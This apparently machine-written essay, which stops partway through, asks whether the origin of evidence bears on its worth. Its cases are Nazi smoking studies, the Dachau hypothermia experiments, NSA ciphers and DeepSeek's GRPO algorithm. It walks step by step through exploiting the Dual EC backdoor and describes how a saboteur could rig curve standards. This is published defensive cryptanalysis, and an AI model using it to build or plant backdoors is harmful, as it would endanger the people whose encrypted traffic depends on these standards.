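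Nobody needs that caution now, because researchers elsewhere repeated the work. In Britain, lung cancer among men over 45 rose sixfold between 1930 and 1945, and according to *Medicine and the Public*, the Medical Research Council called a conference about it in February 1947. Like the German studies, case-control studies in Britain and the United States found that lung cancer patients smoked more than other people. In 1952, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*, Doll and Hill assembled a group of 40,701 British doctors, asked them about their smoking, and followed them for 50 years. A cancer diagnosis couldn't distort the doctors' answers, because they gave them before anyone knew who would fall ill.

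In principle, some other factor could still have made people both smoke and get cancer. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes the standard reply, which is that to explain how much higher smokers' risk is, this factor would have to be at least as strongly associated with lung cancer as cigarettes are, and nobody has found one. None of this depends on whether Müller was honest or what his government wanted, so the origin of the German studies no longer bears on the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, as Boudry argued on the Blog of the APA.

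Opponents of smoking rules have emphasized that origin anyway. Chris Tame, then director of the British smokers' group FOREST, adopted the phrase "health fascism" in a 1989 strategy paper, according to TobaccoTactics' *Denigrating the Tobacco Control Community*. FOREST, which Proctor calls a front for the tobacco industry, even sold one of his books as a guide to the subject. Proctor replies that the Nazis also excelled at rocketry and urged people to exercise, but that this doesn't make the Apollo missions or jogging fascist. He discloses that he has been an expert witness for people suing tobacco companies. That is a reason to check his historical claims, but the strength of his argument about Apollo doesn't depend on who makes it.

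FEE's *There Really Were Health Nazis* (2017) responds to campaigners who call the comparison a fallacy by listing bans the Nazis introduced. The list is accurate but doesn't answer the objection, because the campaigners weren't denying the history. Reason's *So What If Hitler Was an Anti-Smoker?* makes the more careful argument that a state campaign against unhealthy habits fits naturally with the Nazis' collectivism. Someone could accept all the evidence about cancer and still think, on grounds like these, that governments shouldn't stop adults from smoking. But that is an argument about coercion, and its merits don't depend on whether Hitler smoked.

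### The Dachau experiments

The German air force wanted to know how long airmen shot down over the North Sea could survive in the water, and how to warm those it rescued, some of whom died after they were brought on board. In *Nazi Hypothermia Research*, a chapter of a US military textbook on medical ethics, Pozos describes in detail the research that followed. He is a party to the dispute over the data, as one of the hypothermia researchers who have called it useful.

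Animal experiments had already answered many of the air force's questions. Georg August Weltz, who ran an aviation medicine institute in Munich, had found that rapid warming was the best way to revive chilled guinea pigs, a result that a Russian scientist had reported in 1894. The air force wanted confirmation in humans. In August 1942 Sigmund Rascher, a doctor backed by the SS chief Heinrich Himmler, and two trained scientists, Holzlöhner and Finke, began immersing prisoners at Dachau in cold water.

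The doctors used a tank two metres long, wide and deep, and added ice to keep the water between about 2 and 12°C. Some prisoners wore flying gear and life jackets, and others were naked. The doctors recorded body temperature, heart sounds and blood chemistry as the prisoners cooled, then tried to revive them with hot baths, heated sleeping bags, blankets or massage. In some experiments they forced women prisoners to lie naked against the chilled men. Nobody knows how many people died. Leo Alexander, a US Army doctor who investigated after the war, reported 107 experiments and at least 13 deaths, but a technician who had worked for Rascher spoke of 280 to 300 prisoners and 80 to 90 deaths.

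The doctors concluded that hot baths worked best and blankets worst. They also reported that body temperature kept falling after a prisoner left the water, which seemed to explain why rescued airmen died on board. From October, Rascher ran the experiments alone. According to Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte, a Bavarian history institute, he killed more prisoners for autopsy findings to support a conference contribution and his postdoctoral thesis.

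Scientists elsewhere soon used the results. In his 1945 report, Alexander praised the Dachau doctors' accuracy and urged American air-sea rescue services to adopt the hot-water method immediately, though NOVA notes that he later decided the results were unreliable. Physiologists studying how the body regulates its temperature cited the data, as did researchers investigating whether cooling could make open-heart surgery safer. In one comparison with American airmen rescued from cold water, the nonfatal part of the Dachau cooling curves fell within the American range. According to *Ethics in scientific communication* (1994), scientists maintained for almost 50 years that the experiments had produced something valuable.

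### Berger's review

In May 1990 Robert Berger, a researcher in thoracic surgery in Boston, published a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that challenged this use. He told the *New York Times* that the data "cannot advance science or save human lives", according to his Jewish Telegraphic Agency obituary. A much later systematic review, *Is prehospital use of active external warming dangerous for patients*, quotes his main findings. He found that the doctors had no orderly protocol, used inadequate methods and worked erratically. Their report was "riddled with inconsistencies", and many of its conclusions didn't follow from its facts. Berger also found evidence of falsified data and signs that some data were invented.

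Even Pozos's defence of the experiments contains an inconsistency. He gives the body temperature at death as between 24.2 and 25.7°C, but the table he reproduces from the original German records lists seven deaths, none at a body temperature below 25.7°C and one at 29.2°C. A rescue doctor who relied on the lower range would badly underestimate the danger to a patient at 28°C.

Berger also argued that most of Rascher's work couldn't be trusted because he was a murderer. That alone is a weak reason, since a murderer can still record temperatures accurately. Evidence that he invented readings would be a much stronger one. Pozos mentions an allegation that Himmler had caught Rascher falsifying data on another project. The SS killed Rascher in April 1945, but Pozos says the reason isn't known.

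Pozos replies that Holzlöhner and Finke were competent, that the report named Holzlöhner as its main author, and that he presented the results to military doctors who needed accurate advice. He adds that small samples and reports without statistics were normal in 1942. But trained colleagues were a safeguard only until October, when Rascher took over. The air force's wartime need for accurate results doesn't show that the results were accurate. Some of the figures also contradict each other, which the standards of 1942 don't excuse, even if they may excuse the missing statistics.

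More importantly, later researchers confirmed some of the findings ethically. Rascher had reported that another person's body heat was ineffective for rewarming, and Giesbrecht and colleagues found the same for mild hypothermia in 1994. An earlier study confirmed that moderate drinking doesn't change how fast people cool. But neither team let its volunteers get as cold as the prisoners. Where a volunteer study exists, doctors can cite it instead of the Dachau data. The Dachau data would be irreplaceable only at temperatures too dangerous to test again, where readers must rely almost entirely on the reports of the experimenters who killed the prisoners.

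### How the crime affected the data

Pozos holds that unethical research isn't necessarily bad science, and in general he seems to be right. At Dachau, though, some of what made the experiments criminal also made them less reliable. The doctors used starved prisoners, and emaciated people cooled faster, so the results were a poor guide to what would happen to a well-fed pilot. Giesbrecht's team gave the prisoners' condition as one reason for calling the Dachau results unusable.

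Secrecy also kept out criticism. The University of Marburg turned Rascher down because its faculty weren't allowed to read his classified thesis. When Holzlöhner described the experiments to military doctors, nobody is known to have objected, and Pozos suggests this was partly because people who questioned Nazi projects could be prosecuted or killed. The smoking researchers worked under the same dictatorship, but they published, and anyone with access to lung cancer patients could repeat their studies.

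Discounting the results once because the subjects were starved and again because the experiments were cruel would count the same fault twice, but the evidence of falsification is a separate reason to discount them.

Decent people may also be biased toward judging the experiments worthless, because then they don't have to decide whether using the data is ethical. Andrew Ivy, the American physiologist who evaluated the data for the Nuremberg trials, wrote in a book about Nazi medicine that the experiments had no real scientific value. Yet he had said in 1947 that some of the data were "obviously good", and in a 1954 letter he told a colleague that he had once hoped to publish the worthwhile results. His public verdict is therefore weaker evidence that the experiments were worthless than it first appears.

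### Whether to use sound data

If Berger is right, there is little to gain from using the Dachau data. But some findings obtained through wrongdoing may be sound and useful, and people disagree about whether that justifies using them.

One objection to using the research is that it makes scientists complicit. *Indignity of Nazi data* draws on a list, going back to Thomas Aquinas, of ways to share in someone else's wrong. A scientist who builds on the research might be guilty of flattery, by seeming to endorse all of it, and one who cites it without condemning it might be guilty of failing to denounce it. A utilitarian would answer that people can't be complicit in something their actions did nothing to bring about. Defenders of using the research also say that scientists can acknowledge the crime whenever they cite the results, which addresses the failure to denounce it but perhaps not the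 flattery.

Using the data may also disrespect the victims. Pozos defends much of the data but concludes that nobody should use it as a scientific benchmark, because this would treat the people who died as physiological specimens. Relatives of Dachau prisoners have objected that continued use expresses support for Nazi ideas, but he reports that a small number of survivors think it is permissible. Suppressing the data isn't obviously more respectful, since Pozos believes that the world would have largely forgotten these victims if Himmler hadn't kept the files. *Nazi science* (1991), a letter to the journal that published Berger's review, objected that the journal had printed the data it meant to condemn, but it is hard to see how Berger could have exposed the data's flaws without printing them.

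Finally, using the results might reward abuse. Rascher hoped his results would win him a university post, and researchers have less to gain from such experiments if nobody will publish or cite them. Defenders of using the results can reply that Rascher and his regime are long gone, so there is no one left to reward. That reply seems persuasive for experiments done in 1942, but less so for a case Pozos imagines, in which an American military doctor receives a secret report from an existing dictatorship that killed 20 people while testing antidotes to nerve agents. If the report proves useful, the dictatorship's scientists have a reason to do more such experiments.

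The main argument for using Nazi medical data is that it could save lives, and that a patient who needs treatment today shouldn't suffer for what the Nazis did. The argument is strong when the data is accurate and nothing else could replace it.

### The phosgene decision

In March 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency had to decide whether to use data from Nazi experiments on prisoners. Its staff had included the data in a draft study of how different doses of phosgene affect people. Phosgene was used as a poison gas in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics and pesticides. *Head of E.P.A. Bars Nazi Data In Study on Gas* (Shabecoff, 1988) reported that 22 agency employees wrote to the administrator, Lee Thomas, questioning the ethics of using the data and its scientific value. Thomas barred the data from the report. JTA's *EPA Decides to Bar Use of Nazi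 Data*, which relies on an agency spokesman, gives a different date for the letter but the same outcome. The spokesman couldn't recall any earlier agency study that had used Nazi data.

Nixon (1988), in *If The Data's Good, Use It*, objected that the information might save lives. Harvey Swadlow replied in a letter that Nixon had failed to learn what Nazi Germany taught about knowledge without conscience. Nixon and Swadlow disagreed about whether using the data was acceptable, but Thomas's critics also had to show that the data were valid, which the 22 employees doubted.

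Regulators can set limits for phosgene without such experiments. One of the later emergency exposure levels in the National Academies' *Phosgene* starts from rats that developed chemical pneumonia after breathing 2 parts per million for 90 minutes. The committee divided this by about 3 in case humans are more sensitive than rats, and by about 3 again to protect unusually sensitive people, making 10 in all. That gives 0.2 parts per million for 90 minutes. It then converted the result to other durations by Haber's law, on which concentration multiplied by time stays constant for a given effect:

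0.2 ppm × 90 minutes = 0.3 ppm × 60 minutes

Sound human data might have reduced the guesswork in allowing for differences between rats and people. Without it, regulators can compensate by setting a stricter limit, which puts much of the cost of refusing the data on the companies that use phosgene. Fritz Haber, the chemist who directed Germany's gas warfare in the First World War, derived the law itself from phosgene data. Later work has shown that it holds for phosgene within certain limits, so the committee didn't have to rely on Haber's own claim.

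## Ciphers designed by the US National Security Agency

Later researchers could test Haber's law for themselves. Ciphers are harder to check. Tests can show that a cipher encrypts and decrypts messages correctly, but not that it will withstand an attack that only one organization has discovered. The US National Security Agency (NSA) might know of such an attack, since some of its staff protect American communications and others intercept foreign ones. Its record includes a cipher that it seems to have both strengthened and weakened, a random number generator that almost certainly has a backdoor, and two ciphers that an international committee rejected although nobody had broken them.

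### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for a cipher to protect the sensitive data of civilian government agencies. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, point out that the bureau employed no cryptographers, so the NSA evaluated the submissions. The bureau chose a modified IBM design, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Companies and some foreign governments used it widely.

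DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds of the same operations. In each round, eight substitution tables replace groups of six bits with groups of four. The other steps only rearrange bits and combine them in simple ways, so the cipher's strength depends heavily on the tables. The tables were public, but neither IBM nor the agency fully explained why they contained those values. Critics suspected that the agency had arranged the tables so that it could read encrypted messages.

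The critics also complained that the key was only 56 bits long. Someone who has a message and its encrypted version can try every key on the message until one produces the encrypted version. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 72 quadrillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. According to Kostyuk and Landau, an internal NSA history confirmed decades later that the agency had pressured IBM into accepting this length when IBM wanted 64 bits. A 64-bit key would have taken 256 times as long to find. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein gives a longer version of the bargaining in a satirical talk, *Standardization for the black hat*. In his version, IBM opens at 128 bits and the NSA at 32, then IBM comes down to 64 and the NSA goes up to 48, and they settle on 56.

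Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the victim's system to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a few chosen bits, then compares each pair of encrypted messages. Most steps in a cipher like DES change the difference between the two messages in a completely predictable way. The tables are less predictable, but each one turns some differences into certain others more often than would happen by chance. An attacker who can chain these likely changes through nearly all the rounds can work out bits of the key from the pairs that behave as predicted.

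Differential cryptanalysis worked very well on some other ciphers of the time but badly on DES, where it needed about 2^47 (140 trillion) chosen messages. When Biham and Shamir replaced DES's substitution tables with random ones, the cipher became much weaker. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design at IBM, wrote in 1994 that the team had known of the attack since 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept quiet, because explaining the tables would have taught other countries the attack. It is still not entirely clear how the credit for the tables should be divided between IBM and the NSA.

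The critics were right that the key was too short, though. In 1997 volunteers who linked thousands of computers over the internet found a DES key in 96 days. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and two companies spent $250,000 on a special-purpose machine that found one in less than three days.

Trusting or rejecting the whole cipher because of the agency's involvement would have been a mistake, since the tables were sound but the key was too short. The complaint about the key didn't depend on the agency's motives, because anyone in the 1970s could count the possible keys and estimate the cost of a machine to search them. The suspicion about the tables rested on the agency's silence, but the agency turned out to have had another reason for staying silent.

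### How Dual EC could be predicted

Encryption needs random numbers, both for secret keys and for values that two computers send each other openly when they set up a connection. Computers collect a little real randomness from physical events and use it to make a short secret number, which a pseudorandom number generator turns into a long sequence that looks random. Nobody should be able to work out later numbers from earlier ones, since a computer may send one number openly and then use a later one as a key.

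Dual EC, which the NSA designed and NIST standardised in 2006, is a generator of this kind. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding a point P to itself s times gives another point, written sP. A computer can do this quickly even when s has 77 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to go back and find s from P and sP. The standard fixes two points on the curve, P and Q, and the generator keeps a secret number s, called its state. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, set out how it works. Writing x(…) for the horizontal coordinate of a point, and starting from a state s₀, the generator does the following:

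1. It multiplies P by the state, and the result gives the new state: s₁ = x(s₀P).
2. It multiplies Q by the new state, which gives r₁ = x(s₁Q).
3. It drops the first 16 of the 256 bits of r₁ and outputs the other 240.
4. If it needs more bits, it updates the state again, s₂ = x(s₁P), and carries on as before.

Someone who sees the output learns most of x(s₁Q), but this shouldn't help them find s₂, because they can't get from s₁Q back to s₁. Now suppose they know a number d for which P = dQ. They can then predict everything that follows:

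1. They try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits of r₁.
2. For each one, they use the equation of the curve to find a point R with that coordinate. For the right guess, R is s₁Q. (There are two such points, one the negative of the other, but either will do.)
3. They multiply R by d, which gives dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P.
4. The horizontal coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the generator's next state. From this they can calculate the next output, check it against what they see to confirm the guess, and go on to calculate all the later ones.

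The attacker doesn't need to find s₁. Whoever chooses the points can easily arrange to know d by picking a secret number e and publishing Q = eP. Then d is the inverse of e, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by e in the curve's arithmetic. Everyone else has to find d from P and Q, which is the problem nobody knows how to solve. Bernstein and colleagues compare d to a skeleton key and say that an honest designer wouldn't have kept it, but the points would look the same either way.

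Several reviewers found this backdoor, unlike the one in the earlier hypothetical example, which expert reviewers usually miss. They could not find out whether anyone had the key.

### The warnings and the withdrawal

In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer helping to write the standard, emailed Don Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that summer, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He said it could have been generated in a more neutral way, but the NSA had "kyboshed" that idea and he wasn't allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he hadn't seen why this mattered. He had been relying on the NSA for the mathematics, and had written "here's the limit of my competence" in an internal draft.

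Two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom had already worked out the backdoor by January 2005, and the company applied for a patent on ways to use it and ways to prevent it. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem to the American National Standards Institute the same year. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that it had devices already using them, and that other users could reasonably generate their own. NIST then added an appendix explaining how to do that, but advised against it there, and its rules allowed only the NSA's points in products that needed government certification.

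Reviewers also had complaints unrelated to a backdoor. Dual EC was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and in 2006 two papers showed that its output was measurably biased. The second paper found "no reasons to use this generator". NIST still standardised it that June.

In August 2007 Ferguson and Dan Shumow, also of Microsoft, described the attack in a short talk at a cryptography conference, saying only that a backdoor was possible. That November the security writer Bruce Schneier publicised their finding in *Wired* and told readers to avoid Dual EC. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers, and that it wasn't withdrawing the algorithm. Kostyuk and Landau fault NIST for asking whether anyone *had* corrupted the algorithm when it should have asked whether anyone *could* have. Rigged points look the same as honest ones,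 so the lack of evidence didn't show whether the points were rigged.

Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual EC after that. But on 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The *Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness, and that the agency had privately called the work of getting the standard adopted "a challenge in finesse". Dozens of commercial products turned out to include Dual EC, and it was the default generator in RSA Security's widely used cryptographic software library. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. NIST reopened the standard for comment five days after the first reports, advised against using Dual EC later in September, and removed it from its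 recommendations in April 2014.

The agency has never published d or admitted to having it, so the case rests on circumstantial evidence. There is a lot of it, and some of it is hard to explain any other way, such as a change to the standard in March 2007. The 2006 version let a program mix extra data, such as the time of day, into the state before each request for random numbers. This often broke the connection between one output and the next state, which disabled the backdoor. The 2007 version restored the connection by updating the state once more at the end of each request. The official reason was to limit the damage if a thief obtained the generator's state, but Bernstein and colleagues show that a simpler and faster change would have given better protection without repairing the backdoor.

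Richard George, who until 2011 was technical director of the part of the NSA that protects information, gave the agency's side in a talk in May 2014. He said the agency had wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use and hadn't expected anyone else to choose it, because "it looks ugly, it's really slow". He added that others were free to put in their own points. His account doesn't fit well with the $10 million or the certification rule. George also said he had challenged critics to generate their own points and recover data in real life, and nobody had done it. But a month earlier, Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and several colleagues had posted a paper in which they put their own points into commercial software and recovered the keys of encrypted web connections. On a small research cluster, this took at most a few seconds for one version of RSA's library and about an hour for another.

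### The Juniper incident

Even a user who trusted the NSA completely had good reason to avoid Dual EC. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Companies and government agencies use such devices to run virtual private networks, which encrypt traffic between their sites. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) compared dozens of versions of ScreenOS to find out what had happened.

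Juniper had added Dual EC to ScreenOS in 2008. After the Snowden reports, it told customers not to worry because ScreenOS used Juniper's own point Q instead of the NSA's and passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have hidden the numbers an attacker needs to see. Neither precaution worked. The second generator ran in a loop that was supposed to stop when a counter passed 31, but the code that called Dual EC set the same counter to 32, so the loop never ran and the devices sent out raw Dual EC output. The same release also lengthened the random value that a device sends openly when it sets up a connection. The value went from 20 bytes to 32, and an attacker needs to see about 26.

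In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced the company's own Q with a different point. Juniper shipped the new point for more than three years, and anyone who knew its secret number could read the traffic. To confirm that this was possible, the researchers bought one of the devices, installed a Q whose secret they knew, and decrypted a connection using only a recording of it.

Adding a backdoor to a sound product usually takes a lot of suspicious new code, but ScreenOS already had the mechanism for one, and the intruder only had to replace a constant to change who could use it. No test of the output could have detected the switch, because the numbers looked just as random as before. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS for the US government hadn't even noticed that the second generator never ran.

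Nobody outside Juniper knows how the company generated its original Q, or why it chose Dual EC. As far as the researchers could tell, the company's own engineers made the 2008 changes. Juniper has declined to answer questions about them, including at a congressional hearing.

### Simon and Speck

The NSA published two families of lightweight ciphers, Simon and Speck, in June 2013, three months before the reports about Dual EC. Both were meant for small, cheap devices such as sensors and tags, with Simon designed for efficient hardware and Speck for efficient software. In 2014 the agency's representatives proposed both for a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. A working group of national experts debated the proposal for three and a half years, and two of the NSA's designers served as its editors.

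Most of what is publicly known about those meetings comes from two cryptographers who took part as experts and opposed the ciphers. The parts of their account that quote ballots, drafts and the editors' written replies seem reliable. Other parts rest on memory, including their description of a discussion in 2015. They recall that an NSA expert who had also worked on standardising Dual EC called it the elephant in the room, said the agency had apologised, and suggested moving on.

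Much of the argument was about the lack of a design rationale, a document in which people who publish a cipher normally explain their choices and describe the attacks they tried. Other cryptographers can then skip those attacks and try new ones, which matters because few people are able to do the work. Bernstein notes in his satirical talk that about 200 cryptographers spent years on a single NIST competition for a new hash function, a procedure that condenses data into a short fingerprint, and that NIST published at least a dozen other cryptographic documents in the meantime.

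The NSA published Simon and Speck without a security rationale. When experts asked for one in 2015, one of the designers replied that providing it wasn't the designers' job. In the first formal ballot, which closed in early 2017, 15 countries approved the ciphers, 8 disapproved and 26 abstained, which left the proposal just short of the two-thirds it needed. Many of the ballot comments mentioned the lack of a rationale, and the designers supplied one that April, almost four years after publishing the ciphers. It mostly cited attacks that outsiders had already published.

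The experts could check one claim in the rationale. Simon and Speck both repeat a simple operation for a fixed number of rounds, and a cipher's security margin is the share of its rounds that the best attack cannot reach. The designers wrote that the margins averaged about 30% and were over 25% in every case. The experts tried to reproduce this from other statements in the same document. The version of Simon with 128-bit blocks has 68 rounds when used with a 128-bit key. The rationale estimated that the simplest kind of differential or linear attack could reach 37 rounds of this version. Linear attacks are a related method that looks for statistical patterns connecting message and output. The designers estimated "very conservatively" that combining many such attacks could extend this reach by 50%, and an attacker can usually add a round at each end.

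| Allowance for combining attacks | Rounds within reach | Security margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as first published | 37 × 1.5 + 2 = 57.5 | 15% |
| 25%, as revised | 37 × 1.25 + 2 = 48.25 | 29% |

Using the 50% figure, every version of Simon except the smallest had a margin between 12.5% and 27.8%, and by similar reasoning no version of Speck had more than 18.2%. When the experts pointed this out, the designers changed the 50% to 25% and said in a footnote that readers had mistaken a cautious upper limit for an estimate. The change restored the claimed margin almost exactly, but the designers never explained how they had arrived at either number. They had privately told one of the experts that there was probably a statistical weakness reaching 18 rounds. This matches the 50% figure for the smallest version of Simon, where the simplest attacks reach 12 rounds and 12 × 1.5 is 18.

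The calculation isn't an attack, and nobody in the working group had broken either cipher. The designers compared the full ciphers with the attacks that people had published in four years of trying, while the experts calculated how far an attack might go if everything in the rationale was true. Both sets of figures could be right. The experts had found that the rationale didn't support its main claim, which is a reason to want a better rationale and perhaps more rounds.

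At a meeting in Berlin in October 2017, the experts also asked whether the NSA, when it released the ciphers in 2013, already knew all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer. At the working group's meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, after a third ballot of 14 to 8, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted for another draft, and four abstained. The group explained that leaving the ciphers out "is not a statement about the security or the quality of the algorithms", but that the available information didn't give it the level of confidence that the standard required.

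Neal Ziring, a technical director at the NSA, responded that the agency had analysed Simon and Speck for several years, that researchers around the world had studied them since, and that they were "good block ciphers with solid security". Some independent experts partly agreed. Schneier had told everyone to avoid Dual EC, but in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO* (2018) he doubted that Simon and Speck had backdoors. He said he always liked seeing the agency's designs because it was "like examining alien technology".

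There is a technical reason to treat the two cases differently. Dual EC contains a pair of constants that could have come from a secret number, so it has an obvious place for a backdoor. Simon and Speck consist of a few very simple operations, which leave little room to hide one. If the agency had an advantage, it more likely knew a better method of attack than academics did, as it had in the 1970s, and chose a number of rounds that this method could only just break. That is why the experts cared so much about the security margins.

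A different ISO subcommittee, which deals with barcodes and radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, accepted the ciphers later in 2018 and published standards for using Simon and Speck to protect communication with the tags. The ciphers hadn't changed, so their security alone can't explain both decisions. The committees had different members and different uses in mind.

### Refusal to explain as evidence

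The agency's refusal to explain a cipher is only weak evidence of a deliberate weakness if the agency would often refuse to explain a sound cipher too. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new cipher has a 5% chance of containing a deliberate weakness. Also suppose that the agency would refuse to explain a weak cipher 95% of the time and a sound one 70% of the time, since explaining even a sound cipher might reveal secret methods. The refusal then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 and raises the chance of a weakness only from 5% to 6.7%.

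University researchers have no such secrets to protect, and they usually want readers to admire their reasoning. If they would refuse to explain a sound cipher only 2% of the time, a refusal from them would have a likelihood ratio of 47.5 and raise the chance that the cipher is unsound from 5% to about 71%. In this respect the NSA's identity counts in its favour, because its silence is less suspicious than other people's, as the history of the DES tables shows.

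But the agency's assurances wouldn't have been worth much either. The editors could have answered the second Berlin question by saying that the NSA knew of no other attacks, whether or not that was true. The experts needed an analysis that they could repeat, and they had been asking for one since 2015.

A refusal to explain a design can therefore be a good reason not to accept it, even if it is only weak evidence of a flaw. The ISO standard already contained other lightweight ciphers whose designers had explained them, so the working group lost little by rejecting the agency's. In a comment on Schneier's post, Nicholas Weaver supported the rejection without accusing the agency of anything. He thought that some of the proposed keys were too short and that the existing standard, AES, was already efficient enough for most devices.

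Eric Biggers, a developer who wanted to encrypt the storage of inexpensive phones, did not have such a good alternative when he proposed Speck for the Linux operating system. In a message quoted under the same post, he explained that the cipher his team would have preferred was unsafe for this purpose, and that a new method built from it would have had almost no outside review. Speck, he argued, had attracted more analysis than other lightweight ciphers because people distrusted its designers. This is a good point, and an unusual case of a bad reputation improving the evidence for a method. His team still eventually dropped Speck and developed the new method.

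### Constants that anyone can check

Designers can reduce the need to trust them by using a public rule to generate their constants. Dual EC's designers could have hashed a published phrase and used the result as the coordinate of Q. Because a hash function's output is unpredictable, they could not have steered the result towards a Q for which they knew the secret number. This appears to be the sort of neutral method that the NSA told Johnson not to discuss, and Certicom described a version of it in its patent application.

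Another approach is to take the simplest value that works. The elliptic curve M-221, for example, uses the largest prime number below 2^221 and the smallest coefficient above 2 that passes a set of published security tests. Changing the design so that the secret is useless can be even better. Bernstein and colleagues note that if Dual EC had output far fewer bits at each step, an attacker would have had too many missing bits to guess, and the backdoor would have failed whichever points the standard used.

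A public rule is less of a safeguard if the designer chooses it. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) examines this problem through mock advice to a saboteur named Jerry. Jerry works for a standards body and secretly knows of a weakness that affects a small fraction of elliptic curves. He wants the public to adopt one of those curves, and how much he can manipulate the choice depends on what the public checks.

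Some users check very little. In 2011 the French government's security agency published a standard curve without justifying its choice. When users accept a curve like this, Jerry only needs to find a weak curve that passes the usual tests. In the paper's experiments, about 1 random curve in 111 passed, so if his weakness affects one acceptable curve in a million, he should expect to try about 111 million curves, which is easy for a computer. If users also require a related curve called the twist to be secure, only 15 curves in 383,800 pass, and Jerry has to try about 26 billion, which is still possible for an agency with a large budget.

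More careful users want to see that the curve came out of a hash function. This doesn't stop Jerry if he can choose the function's input, called the seed, because he can keep trying seeds until one produces a weak curve. The NSA generated NIST's standard curves from seeds that nobody has explained. There is no public evidence that the curves are weak, but the seeds don't show that they are sound.

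Users can be stricter still and insist that the seed come from somewhere natural, such as the digits of pi. Jerry then has far fewer options, though more than one might think. He can use pi, or some other famous constant, or the cosine of 1. He can choose between several respectable hash functions and several ways of turning the result into a curve, and can defend any of these choices afterwards as the obvious one. If this gives him N different curves to choose from, and each has a chance ε of being weak, *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) gives his chance of finding at least one weak curve as:

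1 − (1 − ε)^N

This is roughly Nε when Nε is small. If the weakness affects one curve in a million and Jerry has a thousand curves to choose from, his chance is about 0.1%. If he has a million, it is about 63%.

The researchers found that the number of options can be that large. They modelled what users might accept under the rules of Brainpool, a standard that derives its curves from natural constants, and concluded that a plausible version would let Jerry exploit a one-in-a-million weakness. One of them, Hülsing, has a short summary on his website, *How to manipulate curve standards*, which describes Brainpool's procedure as the most restrictive in any standard at the time. The researchers called the project *BADA55 Crypto* after a demonstration in which they produced respectable-looking curves whose constants contain the string BADA55 when written in base 16.

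Jerry's plan works only if he knows of a weakness that decades of public research have missed. There may be no such weakness, and none of this shows that anyone has rigged a curve in this way. But "we took it from the digits of pi" is weaker evidence than it sounds if the designers could have looked at a million other derivations first. The company that runs ten tests and publishes one pass creates the same problem, and the remedy is the same. Nobody can choose from a million results if the designers announce the complete rule before anyone has calculated which curve it produces, or if people who distrust one another each contribute part of the seed.

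## DeepSeek's training algorithm and DeepSeek's models

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published a method for training AI models as well as many of the models it has trained. The method is a formula that anyone can read, and outsiders soon found and corrected a flaw in it. Anyone can also download the models, but one of them, R1, consists of 671 billion numbers, and nobody can work out from those numbers everything the model will do. Outsiders have to test it, and they can't try every prompt. Someone who distrusts DeepSeek because it is Chinese therefore has a much weaker case against the method than against the models.

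### How GRPO scores answers

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek published Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm. A model attempts problems, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. GRPO simplifies PPO, an algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO compares each answer's reward with the expected reward, which it trains an extra model to estimate. GRPO instead has the main model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This saves the memory that the extra model would use, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

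Suppose a model answers a maths problem ten times, and a program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. GRPO scores each answer as follows:

score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If five of the ten answers are right, the average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Each right answer then scores +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one answer is right, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the right answer scores +3 and each wrong one about −0.33. GRPO makes the words in answers with positive scores more likely and those in answers with negative scores less likely. If all ten answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

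DeepSeek reported that GRPO raised a small model's score on a set of school maths problems from 82.9% to 88.2%, and on a harder set from 46.8% to 51.7%. The company had an interest in reporting an improvement, but other people could run the algorithm. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), for example, describes using it to train a small model that answers questions about images. The training needed only four graphics processors, and the settings are public.

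### The bias in the formula

DeepSeek used GRPO to train a model called R1-Zero, whose answers grew steadily longer during training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu and colleagues argued that some of this growth might come from GRPO's formula rather than from the model learning to think for longer.

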